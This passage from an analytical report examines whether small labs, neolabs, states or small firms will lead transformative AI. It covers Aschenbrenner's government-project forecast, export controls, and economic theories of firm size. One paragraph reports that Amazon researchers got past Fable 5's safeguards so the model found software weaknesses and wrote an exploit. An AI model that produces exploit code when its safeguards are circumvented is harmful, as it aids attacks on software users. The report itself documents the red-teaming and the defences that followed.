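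The replacement effect is a plausible explanation, but there are others. Google's managers told staff in late 2022 that a company of its standing had more to lose than a startup if a chatbot gave false answers. This risk is also a disadvantage of size, but it is distinct from the replacement effect. OpenAI also bet earlier than Google's leaders that the same method would keep improving with far more compute. Google's researchers were split between two laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, which may have made it harder for the company to concentrate its resources on one model. Because these causes were all present at once, it is hard to tell how much each one mattered.

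Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, also fits Arrow's argument. It had only a few per cent of the search market, so it had little to lose if people began asking chatbots instead. It put OpenAI's technology into its search engine in February 2023. Google's reluctance gave OpenAI an opening, but OpenAI took advantage of it with the help of Microsoft's compute.

After ChatGPT's release, Google could no longer consider the threat unlikely. It opened its Bard chatbot to the public in March 2023, merged its two AI laboratories in April and released the first Gemini models in December. By late 2025 Gemini was at or near the top of many rankings, though by May 2026 it was behind in agentic coding. Google lost the lead but remained among the top developers because it had the staff and chips to recover.

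A small developer that exploits a neglected method may therefore have only a year or two before larger ones put major resources into it. OpenAI used that time to raise money and grow. A team hoping to build transformative AI while still small would need to avoid alerting its rivals the way OpenAI did, by releasing a product used by millions of people.

### A method that might need very little compute

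In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes defends Yudkowsky's picture of a "brain in a box in a basement". He expects the most powerful AI to come from a method closer to how the human brain learns, rather than from language models. Nobody has found this method yet, but he thinks its core is simple enough for a small group to work out.

The brain shows that some method can learn a language, a trade and new science from one person's experience, without reading trillions of words. Byrnes thinks that if researchers found such a method, a system with human-level ability might run on a single gaming chip. He also thinks that getting from the first unimpressive results to a system far beyond human ability might take very little work, perhaps thirty person-years or less. A dozen people could do that much work in under three years, and outsiders might get no warning.

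A rough calculation shows why the compute could be affordable. Joseph Carlsmith (2020) estimated for the foundation Open Philanthropy that about 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough to match the brain, though anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ was plausible. At 10¹⁵ a second, thirty years of learning, or about a billion seconds, would take about 10²⁴ operations. If a chip costs $2 an hour and works at a quarter of its rated speed, that comes to roughly $2 million. Carlsmith's high figure would raise the cost to about $200 million, which a neolab could afford but a group in a basement could not.

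The calculation covers one successful run, but researchers would need many failed runs before it, as they do with language models. Small experiments might be enough to find a brain-like method, but some methods work well on small problems and fail on large ones. Evolution also shaped the brain extensively before any child began to learn. The genome is too small to hold much knowledge, but it might hold many small, well-tuned settings that researchers would have to discover one at a time.

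Numenta, founded in 2005, and Vicarious, founded in 2010, both took ideas from the brain, but neither reached the forefront of AI development. Alphabet bought Vicarious in 2022. Two failures can't show that brain-inspired methods are hopeless, but they are evidence that a talented team needs more than the right source of ideas. Meanwhile, language models have learned to do many things that sceptics thought would require a new method.

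Low computing requirements would also have mixed effects on who leads. Thousands of small groups could try, which would make it more likely that one of them is first. But if a system needs only one chip, a company with a million chips can run a million copies as soon as it learns the method. Byrnes's guess about how quickly a small group could finish the last steps therefore matters as much as the amount of compute a system needs.

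### The neolabs so far

The neolabs are a current test of whether researchers with new methods can compete. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* covers six of them, most of which are pursuing ideas their founders thought the large companies were neglecting. David Silver, who led work on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) at DeepMind, wants systems to learn from experience instead of human data. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is building models that predict how the physical world behaves. Discovery Loop, led by the former Google engineer Jeff Dean, aims to automate machine learning experiments.

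The table gives FutureSearch's figures. The scores are from the Artificial Analysis index, where fifth place was 54 in October 2026. Each range runs from the date by which FutureSearch gives the laboratory a 10% chance of having a frontier model to the date by which the chance reaches 90%. "Never" means FutureSearch sees at least a 10% chance that the laboratory will never have one.

| Neolab | Capital raised | Released models | Median date for a frontier model | Range |
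|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (Ilya Sutskever) | About $8 billion | None | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 |
| Reflection AI (Misha Laskin) | About $4.6 billion, part of it unconfirmed | Beam 1.0, scoring 30 | October 2031 | June 2028 to never |
| Thinking Machines (Mira Murati) | At least $2 billion | Inkling and Inkling-Small, scoring 25 and 26 | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 |
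| Ineffable Intelligence (David Silver) | $1.1 billion | None | October 2036 | August 2029 to never |
| Discovery Loop (Jeff Dean) | Reportedly hundreds of millions of dollars | None | January 2038 | June 2029 to never |
| AMI Labs (Yann LeCun) | $1.03 billion | None | June 2039 | September 2030 to never |

The six have together raised about $17 billion, less than a sixth of what OpenAI announced in one round in February 2026. Nvidia provided $5 billion of Safe Superintelligence's money in July 2026, along with priority access to its next generation of chips, according to FutureSearch. Even so, the median forecasts for compute at the end of 2028 are only 0.9 gigawatts for Thinking Machines, the most of the six, and 0.29 for Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI already had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

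The laboratories are spending their money differently. Safe Superintelligence has only about 50 people, while Reflection AI grew from roughly 60 to 230 in about a year. Reflection rents compute from SpaceX for $150 million a month, under a lease that either side can end with 90 days' notice. Its reported capital would cover about two and a half years of that lease if it spent the money on nothing else.

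FutureSearch counts a released model as a frontier model if it ranks in the top five on a recognised index. A laboratory that releases nothing can qualify through reporting and the judgement of independent experts. FutureSearch first estimated a date for each laboratory individually, then adjusted it for obstacles they all face, such as the incumbents' resources and the chance of a takeover. The adjustments moved every date later, by a few months for Safe Superintelligence and by several years for Discovery Loop.

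This test suits Reflection AI and Thinking Machines, which are building language models and have so far produced weak ones. It is less informative about AMI Labs or Ineffable Intelligence, because an index made mostly of language tasks might not reflect a breakthrough in learning from experience until someone had turned it into a general-purpose product. The threshold is also harder to reach than a place among the five best developers, because one large developer can hold several of the top five places.

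The forecast's author concludes that OpenAI or Anthropic will have built superintelligence before any neolab has "anything serious", but his numbers are less decisive. He cites a forecast of superhuman AI around 2031, which is when he gives Safe Superintelligence an even chance of having a frontier model. He also gives five of the six neolabs at least a 10% chance each of having one by August 2029. If those chances were independent, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 41% or more. The true figure is lower because the chances are far from independent, since all five neolabs would suffer if the current methods kept improving. But it could still be well above any single neolab's chance.

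The forecasts don't estimate how likely a neolab would be to go on to pass the leaders. A new method that suddenly worked could make the ranking of earlier models irrelevant.

Investors may back these companies without expecting them to lead. FutureSearch argues that the investors must be betting on slow progress, with language models levelling off before AI can improve itself rapidly. That would explain some of the investment, but a startup can also repay its investors by selling a useful product or being acquired.

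### When a large firm buys the discoverer

In the example at the start of this section, a newcomer that owned the better product would earn 70 a year from it, and the incumbent would gain 100 from owning it, so both could profit from a sale at any price between those figures. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, argued that when inventors can sell their rights, an incumbent doesn't need to win the race itself. The firms that are best at research make the discoveries, and the incumbent buys the rights to them.

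Google has several times paid for AI talent and technology from smaller organisations. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, trained a network that recognised objects in photographs far better than its rivals, using two video game chips for less than a week. The three formed a company and sold it to Google at auction for $44 million. In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, then a young London laboratory. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, left Google in 2021 after it declined to release his chatbot, and co-founded Character.AI. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed the startup's technology and brought him back.

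Shapiro (2012) notes in *Competition and Innovation* that purchases like these can speed up the use of a startup's invention, because the buyer has the other things needed to use it. For an AI method, that is mainly compute. Axios wrote in November 2025, in *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall*, that giants might eventually buy promising startups that ran short of resources.

A buyer can also shut a project down. A study by Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), described by Clancy and Dyèvre, found that large drug companies were more likely to abandon a project they had acquired if it overlapped with drugs they already sold. An AI company might do the same with a method that threatened its main product, but only if it expected no rival to find it, because abandoning a method is riskier than using it when there are several strong competitors.

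Whether a small organisation has led the way depends on when a larger one takes it over, just as it depends on when a state seizes a project. If Google buys a laboratory for an early idea and then spends three years turning it into transformative AI, the decisive project starts inside a large organisation. In practice the boundary may be hard to draw. Alphabet, Google's parent, is an investor in Discovery Loop and supplies its computing for the first year, so it may benefit from the discoveries without buying the laboratory.

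Founders can refuse to sell, but a large company may still be able to acquire their idea by hiring a few people, if those people know most of it. Meta tried to buy Safe Superintelligence in 2025, according to press reports, and Sutskever turned the offer down. Meta then hired the company's chief executive, Daniel Gross, and later a co-founder of Thinking Machines.

Founders who believe they are close to transformative AI have less reason to sell, because no ordinary offer would match what they expect their company to be worth, but their need for compute could still force them to. A discoverer therefore has the best chance of staying independent if its method needs little compute, as in Byrnes's scenario. A neolab that finds a better way to train enormous models would probably have to bring in a cloud company or a very large investor before it could use the method.

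## Whether states will take the lead

A government with legal authority can compel founders who could refuse a company's offer. A state can lead in AI by building a system with its own staff or with contractors it directs. It can also take over a project that someone else started and direct it from then on. Or it can decide what companies may develop, sell or export while they keep running their own projects.

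Whether a state is building an AI system or only buying one depends on who decides what the system will be. The two are easy to confuse because the same engineers may do the work either way. An army that buys access to a finished model on the seller's terms is a customer. If it specifies the model and pays for the training, it is building one, even if a private company employs everyone involved.

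### Aschenbrenner's government project

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would end up in charge of the decisive AI project. Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an AI investment fund. He expected the mood in Washington to darken around 2026 or 2027, a government project to start by 2028 at the latest, and AI much smarter than humans to arrive by 2030.

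Aschenbrenner gave three main reasons for expecting a government project. First, he thought officials would recognise the stakes as models improved and then act suddenly, as they did over Covid in March 2020 after weeks of doing little. Second, he expected the military value of transformative AI to be so overwhelming that no government would leave it to a chief executive, any more than it would let one command nuclear weapons. Third, he argued that private companies can't keep it safe from Chinese spies, because that would take strict vetting of staff, physically guarded data centres and help from the intelligence agencies. He thought that security alone might make a government project necessary.

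He mostly describes a takeover. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. He thought the arrangement might look more like the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin than like nationalisation. But Boeing also sells airliners commercially, so a laboratory with a big military contract and its own commercial models would resemble Boeing too, even though the state would not be running the decisive project.

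### Alarm without a takeover

Officials now talk about AI much as Aschenbrenner expected. Donald Trump calls it "super intelligence" and announced a Super Intelligence Force in October 2026, the week after he met the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). He said at the time that many people expect AI to affect humanity more than the industrial revolution did (iDNES.cz, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, 2026).

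So far this has not led to a government project. The Force's head, Jay Clayton, has to coordinate federal work on AI and prepare "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind*. His remit doesn't include building a model. In his executive order of 2 June, Trump told the government to work "collaboratively with the private sector", according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order, which they probably wouldn't have done if it had threatened to take them over.

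Today's models have military value, but it is not yet overwhelming. American forces reportedly used Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Soon afterwards, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute that involved surveillance and the use of AI in autonomous weapons. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) mentions both episodes. The government tried to stop using Claude, though it would presumably have tried to secure the model if it had thought it indispensable. It could do without Claude because several companies sell models of similar quality. If one company pulled far ahead of the others, the case for seizing it would be much stronger.

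Aschenbrenner's most testable forecast was about security. In June 2024 he predicted that within one to two years the United States would lose vital secrets about AGI, meaning AI with roughly human-level general ability, to the Chinese Communist Party (quoted by Axios in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, 2024). The two years ended in June 2026, and in December the best Chinese models were still several months behind the leading ones. They would probably have been closer if their makers had obtained the leaders' most important secrets, though a state might keep stolen secrets for its own use. Chinese developers have learned a great deal from American models through distillation, but that doesn't require breaking into servers.

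These events show that officials can become worried about AI and still prefer to let companies build it. They don't refute Aschenbrenner, because his deadline for the government project is 2028.

### The comparison with the Manhattan Project

Aschenbrenner takes as his model the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. According to its accounts, the project had cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. The table gives the Congressional Research Service's estimate of the project's share of the economy. The other shares assume an American economy of about $32 trillion a year.

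| | Manhattan Project | American AI companies, 2026 | Aschenbrenner's project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 125,000 at the peak | About 9,300 at OpenAI and Anthropic together | A few hundred core researchers |
| Cost | $1.9 billion in all | $745 billion in one year's capital spending plans at four companies | Trillions of dollars |
| Share of the US economy | About 0.4% in the peak year | About 2.3% | About 3% of a year's output for each trillion |
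| Source of the money | Government | Customers, investors and lenders | Largely Congress |

The staff figures aren't quite comparable, since most of the 125,000 built or operated factories, while the 9,300 exclude the people who build data centres. The $745 billion includes spending abroad and on things other than AI.

The comparison fits in two respects. First, most of the money in both cases goes on physical plant. The factories that made uranium and plutonium at Oak Ridge and Hanford took more than four fifths of the bomb's cost, while the laboratory at Los Alamos, where physicists designed it, took about 4%. Second, the government was slow to start. Albert Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research, about $135,000 in 2024 money, and the full effort began in December 1941. The government's spending in 1940 was a badly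 misleading guide to its intentions, and the same could be true in 2026.

The comparison with the atomic bomb fails on funding. In the 1940s no company would have built a uranium plant for profit, so the state had to pay for the bomb. A project that took 0.4% of the American economy today would cost about $128 billion a year, and four companies plan to spend nearly six times that. Lack of private money would be a reason for the government to step in only if investors lost confidence.

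Hundreds of millions of people also already use AI, so a government that moved the best laboratories into a closed project would have to keep their products running or take them away from voters. A government project might protect its secrets better than a startup would, but it could still lose the most important ones, as the Manhattan Project, Aschenbrenner's own example, did. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949.

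### How the state already controls AI companies

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Any foreign person, in the United States or abroad, would need a licence to use them, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, as Free Press Journal explained in *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*.

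The government acted because researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic replied that less capable models could do the same. It trained a filter that blocked the method more than 99% of the time, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 went back on general sale, but Mythos 5 returned only for approved American organisations. OpenAI accepted a similar request to launch GPT-5.6 first to "a small group of trusted partners", according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

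For nearly three weeks, officials who owned no part of Anthropic decided whether it could sell its best models. They did not choose what it researched, and they relented once it changed its safeguards. Courts can also limit this kind of power. After Anthropic sued over the "supply chain risk" label, a federal judge paused the label, though an appeals court refused to do so in a separate case.

The voluntary accord of September 2026 is much milder. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI agreed with Trump to introduce internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the signing, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). At a meeting on 3 December, the companies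 agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

The companies choose their own auditors, and the government can't punish a company that misses a deadline. So the accord gives the state information and some influence, but little control. That could change, because the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

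Public ownership would go further, depending on the size of the stake. Trump told reporters in June that he was open to it, saying "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Black Engineer's *America's New AI and Quantum Tech Strategy* describes two plans. OpenAI reportedly suggested giving the government 5% of its shares, worth about $43 billion at its valuation then. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the biggest AI companies, payable in shares, which would give the government voting rights and equal representation on their boards. A 5% stake would mainly bring in money, while Sanders's plan could amount to a takeover, since the government could block any decision it disliked.

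In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) argues that the nationalisation of AI has already begun, through shareholdings, subsidies, government contracts and export controls. This is a useful list of the ways governments gain influence, but calling them all nationalisation hides the difference between stopping a company from selling a model and telling it which model to build.

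### Control across borders

The US government also has some control over Chinese projects, because they depend on foreign chips. On 16 November 2026 it tightened its restrictions again, including on data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the best chip China could still buy under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that China was ordering few of them while it tried to develop its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

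Trump landed in Shenzhen two days later for his third summit of the year with China's leader, Xi Jinping. In September the two governments had agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026) and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). According to Bessent, they agreed in Shenzhen that neither would launch a major military operation without human involvement. *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* reports that Trump also said he and Xi wanted at least minimal safeguards on AI, but admitted that they had not defined any.

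The summit produced no major breakthrough, and the dispute over chips continued, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Both governments regard AI as a matter between states, as Aschenbrenner predicted. But they have been negotiating over how to use AI and who may buy chips, and neither has announced a national project to build it.

### A slow adopter of other people's AI

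A government that wanted to build a leading system itself would need people who understand AI and an organisation that can act quickly. Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, argues that the US government is short of both. It pays technical staff too little, buys software through slow procedures, and keeps much of its data in old systems or on paper. Employees who try something new take the blame if it fails and gain little if it works.

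Vaintrob expects the government to fall further behind, partly because companies that use AI well earn money and experience that help them use the next version. A constant delay can also become a greater disadvantage as progress speeds up. If the best systems doubled in capability every year and an agency always used last year's, the agency would always have half the capability of the leading users, but the difference would double each year.

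Brookings, a Washington think tank, found more activity than this might suggest. It examined agencies' published lists of their AI uses and interviewed current and former technical staff at eight agencies. The lists grew from 710 uses in 2023 to more than 3,600 in 2025. Some of the growth came from clearer reporting rules, and a few agencies had listed ordinary statistical software. Of the uses with a reported stage, nearly 60% were at the pilot stage or earlier. Five large agencies accounted for more than half of all uses.

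Hiring looks worse. Only about 1,600 of the more than 56,000 technical jobs that the federal government had advertised since 2016 mentioned AI. Between the start of 2025 and April 2026 it advertised just 160 full-time posts that required AI expertise, while Anthropic alone added more than 4,000 staff in under two years. Agencies also start planning their budgets a year and a half before the money becomes available, so the model they wanted may be out of date by the time they can buy it. Contractors had helped develop 72% of the systems in full use for which agencies gave details, which suggests that agencies often need outside help to complete their systems.

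However, the Defense Department and some intelligence agencies don't have to publish such lists, and they are the most likely to run a secret project. Vaintrob notes that the Defense Department accounts for 70–90% of federal AI contracts. The civilian record is therefore a poor guide to what the military could do, though the military also buys most of its technology from companies.

Slow adoption makes it unlikely that the US government will build a leading model from scratch. It is much weaker evidence against the government taking over an AI company, because the government would also gain the company's staff if they agreed to stay. Vaintrob herself warns that a crisis could push the government from neglecting AI to adopting it in a hurry.

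### Catching up and pioneering

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey has a more general reason to doubt that states will lead. In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (Frey, 2025), he argues that centralised systems are good at catching up with known technology but poor at finding what comes next. A planner can organise thousands of people around a method that works, but nobody knows in advance which new method will succeed, so it helps to have many independent groups trying different ones.

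His examples come mostly from the computer revolution. The Soviet Union put its computer research in a centrally run city, Zelenograd, and fell far behind Silicon Valley. By 1980 Japanese car workers were 17% more productive than American ones, and about two thirds of Japan's research went into improving processes. But Japan lost ground when software became more important. Western Europe's planned economies also grew quickly after the war and then struggled to change course.

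But the Soviet Union also launched the first satellite and the first person into space, and the United States built the first atomic bomb. Those states pioneered when they had a definite goal and could tell whether they were getting closer. How far Frey's argument applies to AI therefore depends on what is still needed to build transformative AI. If today's methods plus far more compute will be enough, a state could organise the work much like those projects. If researchers still need several new ideas, a company or a small laboratory is more likely to find them.

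Frey thinks new ideas are needed. He pointed out that language models had grown 10,000-fold between 2019 and 2024 but scored only about 5% on ARC, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar puzzles. That evidence is now out of date. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the original version of the test, according to ARC Prize, which runs it. Much of the progress came from new training methods as well as larger models, so Frey could still be right that exploration matters. But large companies did most of that exploring, which weakens his case for small organisations more than his case against states.

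### China's hold on its AI companies

China's government has more ways to direct its companies than America's does. Since 2023, companies there have had to register chatbots with the authorities before offering them to the public. State investors hold small "golden shares" in some technology businesses. In 2021, for example, a state investor took 1% of a subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the right to appoint a director. According to Frey, the government also steers licences, credit and contracts towards companies it trusts politically.

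He argues that this works against the companies most likely to invent something. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, had weak political connections but became one of China's most innovative developers. The government hadn't picked it as a national champion, though it could have taken the company over at any point, much as the Chinese state does with DeepCent in *AI 2027*.

The Chinese government could take over its country's AI companies more easily than the US government could take over American ones, because the courts would be less of an obstacle. But Chinese companies own so little of the world's AI compute that even a unified Chinese project would start well behind the leading American companies.

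### Whether the West should have a single project

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, asked in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024) whether merging the leading laboratories would be a good idea. They weren't sure, but leaned against it because it risked concentrating power. A single project would have no Western competitor, would probably give the public less access to advanced AI, and would be closely tied to the US government.

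Merging the Western laboratories into one project would end the race among them, which might otherwise lead them to cut corners on safety. But it could alarm China into speeding up its own work. The effect on security is uncertain, because a single project would have more resources to protect itself but would be a more attractive target and might provoke attacks earlier. Governments could help several companies improve their security without merging them.

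Aschenbrenner argues that the government must run the project because companies can't protect their secrets alone. But officials could vet staff and help guard data centres while the companies stayed independent, much as they protect secret work at private arms manufacturers.

### A joint project by mid-sized countries

Countries other than the United States and China might build a leading system together. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that they already have most of what they need. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in such countries. The European Union has committed more than €20 billion to computing for AI, including five "gigafactories" that should each have over 100,000 specialised chips by 2027. The countries in the partnership would share the cost of training a model, and each would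 then run its own copy.

The figure of 87 includes people who left for the United States, and a joint project would have to win them back. It would also need more chips. The five gigafactories would have a little over 500,000 between them, which might roughly match what SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five leading developers, used at the end of 2025. But OpenAI was already using nearly three times as much, and all the leaders will have grown by 2027.

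The article's precedents are the physics laboratory CERN, the aircraft maker Airbus and the fusion project ITER. They show that countries can share the cost of a very expensive project, but not that they can complete one quickly. Airbus began in 1970 and first delivered more aircraft than Boeing in 2003. ITER's partners signed their agreement in 2006 and now plan to start research operations in 2034. A joint AI project could give its members a model that no foreign government could switch off, which would be valuable after what happened to Fable 5. But it would be much less likely to overtake companies that release new models every few months.

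### Which kind of state leadership is likely

Control is by far the most likely, and the United States and China already exercise it. It will probably grow as models become more dangerous, because a government can impose it quickly and leave investors to pay for development.

A takeover is less likely over the next few years, but a serious attack, a proven theft or one company's sudden lead could change that. According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said a government project might be the better way to build AGI, but that it "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory". He has an interest in the answer, but the accord and the June order also suggest that a takeover is less likely. If a government took over a company late in the development, the company would still have led it.

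A state building the first transformative system from scratch is the least likely outcome. The US government has the money but employs few of the people needed, China lacks the chips, and the mid-sized countries would first have to agree with one another.

State control also works best on large, visible companies. The Commerce Department could cut off users' access to Fable 5 because one known company ran it on its own and its partners' servers. The department could not have recalled an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded, or sent an order to a small team it had never heard of.

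## What a small team can do with AI tools

A ten-person firm can't build a leading model, but it can rent nearly the same models as a bank or an army, often at a similar price per request. Whether it could become a leading user of AI depends on whether the tools help small organisations more than large ones. If they tripled what every organisation could do, a company of 50,000 would keep the same relative lead over it. The small firm gains ground only if AI removes a disadvantage of being small, or if large organisations are worse at using it.

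### Why firms grow and why they stop

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when people could buy one another's services. He answered that using the market costs more than the price of the service, because a buyer also has to find suppliers, compare them, agree on a contract and check the work. A firm avoids some of this by employing people and telling them what to do. But managing employees also costs money, and it gets harder as the firm grows. Coase argued that a firm keeps taking on work until doing one more job inside costs as much as buying it outside.

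Suppose a company needs a contract reviewed. An outside lawyer charges $1,000, and finding and briefing her takes $300 of staff time. An employee would cost $1,100 in pay and $250 in management for the same job. The outside lawyer is $50 cheaper, but AI could change that.

| | Cost of buying the review | Cost of doing it in-house | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | $1,300 | $1,350 | Buying |
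| AI cuts the cost of dealing with outsiders by $200 | $1,100 | $1,350 | Buying |
| AI cuts the cost of management by $200 | $1,300 | $1,150 | In-house |
| AI cuts both by $200 | $1,100 | $1,150 | Buying |

If AI mainly makes it cheaper to deal with outsiders, small firms can buy services that large firms provide for themselves, but if it mainly makes management cheaper, large firms can grow further before they become unwieldy. AI might also review contracts for a few dollars. This would save a large company money on lawyers, and a small company that had been signing contracts without reading them could have them reviewed for the first time.

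Management takes more work when more people may need to keep one another informed. Among n people there are n(n − 1)/2 possible working links, or 45 for ten people and 4,950 for a hundred. Large firms avoid most of these links by dividing people into teams. If a hundred people work in ten teams of ten and only the team leaders talk to other teams, there are 450 links within the teams and 45 between the leaders, 495 in all. But most people then hear about other teams' work second-hand.

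AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, could let a firm do more work without adding as many communication links as hiring would. If ten people each direct ten agents of their own, there are 45 links between people and 100 between people and agents. That is far fewer links than a hundred employees would have, which is a great advantage if an agent can do an employee's job. But agents that change the same program or write to the same customers also need coordinating, and each person has to check the work of ten agents. A large company can also give each of its employees ten agents.

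### Knowledge that headquarters lacks

In 1945, Friedrich Hayek, another economist, pointed to a different limit on large organisations. He argued that a central planner could never gather all the "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place" that good decisions need. A shipper knows which lorries are half empty, and a shopkeeper knows what a regular customer likes. Hayek was arguing against planning a whole economy, but the same problem affects the head office of a café chain, which knows less about each neighbourhood than the local manager does.

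Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case. It turns more local knowledge into data that can travel, and it lets a headquarters take in more of that data at once. They analyse a business with N local managers and a headquarters that can handle K of their branches at a time. If local knowledge can travel, central ownership is sure to produce more than local ownership when:

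λ > (N / K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) / (N − 1))

Here λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and α is the share of the uncoordinated return that a manager could earn without headquarters. In a chain of 100 cafés with α at 0.2, coordination has to multiply returns by about 2.4 to meet the condition if headquarters can handle only 50 cafés. If AI lets headquarters handle all 100, a factor of about 1.2 is enough. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore expect AI to lead to larger firms and local managers with less independence.

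But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow that if a headquarters' knowledge also becomes easy to transfer to local businesses, local ownership can become workable where it wasn't before. For example, an independent café could use AI to plan its stock, rotas and accounts about as well as a chain does. They still expect central control to prevail where branches depend heavily on one another, as in a delivery network. They also think local decisions may work better in turbulent times and in rare situations on which AI has little data.

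Their historical evidence comes mostly from shops. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies built a computer system to tell each branch when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of American retail spending in 1982 but about a quarter in 2017. Information technology was probably one of several causes, since chains built expensive private systems that a corner shop could not copy. Anyone can rent a leading language model, so AI may affect small shops differently.

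They also cite research that found that American firms which invested more in information technology grew mainly in sales rather than staff. AI could likewise produce companies with very high revenue and few employees.

### Agents inside firms and between them

Most of the reasons economists have given for limits on firm size concern people. Employees can pass on only part of what they know, and managers have to make sure they are working. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out that neither problem has to apply to AI agents. Agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers can try to train them not to shirk. If agents learn from their work, an insurer that handles a million claims will improve its agents faster than one that handles a thousand, and it can copy each improvement to all its agents.

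In one theoretical model, such savings build up until the economy shifts suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate in many industries. But the argument about learning is strongest for firms that control their own models. If a small firm rents agents from a supplier that learns from all its customers, it may get much of the same improvement without handling many claims itself.

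Hadfield and Koh also describe how agents could make markets work better. An agent could compare thousands of suppliers and check their prices at almost no cost, which would help a small firm buy services and find customers. However, agents may misjudge what their users want, and they lack the legal identity and records that allow strangers to trust each other in business. These problems matter less inside a company, which is already responsible for everything its agents do there. Large firms might therefore use agents to reduce their management costs before small firms can use them to buy and sell more easily.

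In *Organizing Intelligence*, Gonzalez (2026), who heads organisational AI research at Google DeepMind, imagines asking an AI system to find new suppliers of raw materials so as to cut a company's carbon footprint by 25% without raising its costs. The agents would have to research suppliers around the world, collect bids and negotiate, and he judged that none available in early 2026 could do all of it. He expects more advanced AI to let startups take on problems that only large, well-funded institutions could tackle before, though his employer sells AI to startups.

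### One person with AI and two without

We can't tell from theory which costs will fall more, but an experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble measured how far AI can replace a colleague. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) first reported the experiment as a working paper. The later journal version covers 791 employees, who each spent a day between May and July 2024 on a real problem from their own part of the business, such as finding an idea for a new product or package.

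The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in a pair, and with or without a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each pair had one member from research and one from the commercial side, like the company's usual teams for early ideas. People given the tool received an hour of training. Expert judges scored each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or whether they had used AI.

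| Who worked on the proposal | Number of proposals | Average quality, in standard deviations above one person without AI | Chance of a place in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | 154 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Two people without AI | 115 | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | 126 | 0.39 | 15.0% |

A gain of 0.37 standard deviations means a score about 9.6% higher. One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. People working alone with AI averaged 0.13 standard deviations higher, but that difference is about the size of the uncertainty in each estimate. Adding a second person to someone with AI barely raised average quality.

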